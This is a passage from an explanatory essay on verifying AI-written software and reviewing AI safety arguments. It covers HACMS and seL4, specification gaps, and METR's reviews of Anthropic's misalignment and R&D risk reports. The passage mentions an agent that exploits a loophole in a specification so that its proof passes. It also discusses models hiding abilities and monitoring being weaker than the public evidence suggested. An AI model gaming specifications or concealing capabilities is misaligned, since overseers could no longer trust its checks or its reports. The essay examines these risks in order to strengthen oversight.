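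HACMS, a US defence research programme that predates the current models, is an encouraging precedent for verified software. It used formally verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, and they withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. The work needed for proofs limited wider use because it scaled badly with program size. Proofs that take less work address that obstacle, but Ammann wrote in May 2026 that the ability to verify AI-written software had not kept up with the speed at which AI writes it. The Claude Opus 4.6 result shows that speed, but it isn't an example of software proved correct.

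As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will accept the proof. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but they might miss a similar one in a specification of several hundred pages, and an agent under pressure to finish may find the loophole before they do. Ammann therefore expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

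Language models can help write specifications, as the National Academies committee noted, but someone still has to confirm that the formal version means what people intended. This is fairly easy in mathematics, where experts agree on the definitions. It gets harder the more closely a property relates to human harm.

| What the AI produces | What a checker can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
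| A mathematical proof | Every step follows | Whether the formal statement is the intended theorem |
| A sorting program | The output is in order and has the same items | Whether the compiler and the hardware are correct |
| A firewall | Only permitted messages get through | Whether a permitted message can do harm |
| A command to a drug pump | The dose is below a stated limit | Whether the limit is right for this patient |
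| A DNA sequence | It matches nothing on a list of known dangers | Whether it is harmful in a way nobody has listed |

More computing power would not fill the right-hand column for the last two rows. A doctor has to choose the dose limit from medical evidence, which a better theorem prover doesn't produce. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That is a sensible form for a requirement, but someone must still define "harmful outcome", estimate what would happen if the system did nothing, and decide how much extra risk is acceptable. People affected by the system may disagree about the acceptable risk, and the programme has separate work on settling such disagreements fairly.

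### An outside review of a safety argument

When developers can't prove that a general-purpose model is safe, they have to argue for its safety in some other way. Anthropic does so in regular risk reports. In its August 2026 report, the section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) resembles an assurance case. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that undetected misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably limit the damage, and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

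METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the argument on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

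They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited works only while they stay limited. It resembles the reasoning behind a Level D approval in aviation, where developers can skip some checks because the software couldn't do much damage. But an aircraft's altitude adviser doesn't become able to fly the aircraft in its next version, while each new generation of general-purpose models can do more than the last. The strongest part of this safety argument therefore gets weaker with every release, and the reviewers found the parts that would have to replace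 it inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part of their text, though it made no redactions. METR could not demand further tests or refuse approval, as an aviation authority can.

Two other reviews support this. In May, METR (2026) assessed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. The report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*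 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much better access for the November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a second reviewer might have read it differently.

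Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such claims is premature. AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A formal certificate would be easier to share, because anyone can rerun the checker, and cryptographic methods can confirm some proofs without revealing their contents. But those methods need a precise property, and the claim "this model is not misaligned" doesn't provide one.
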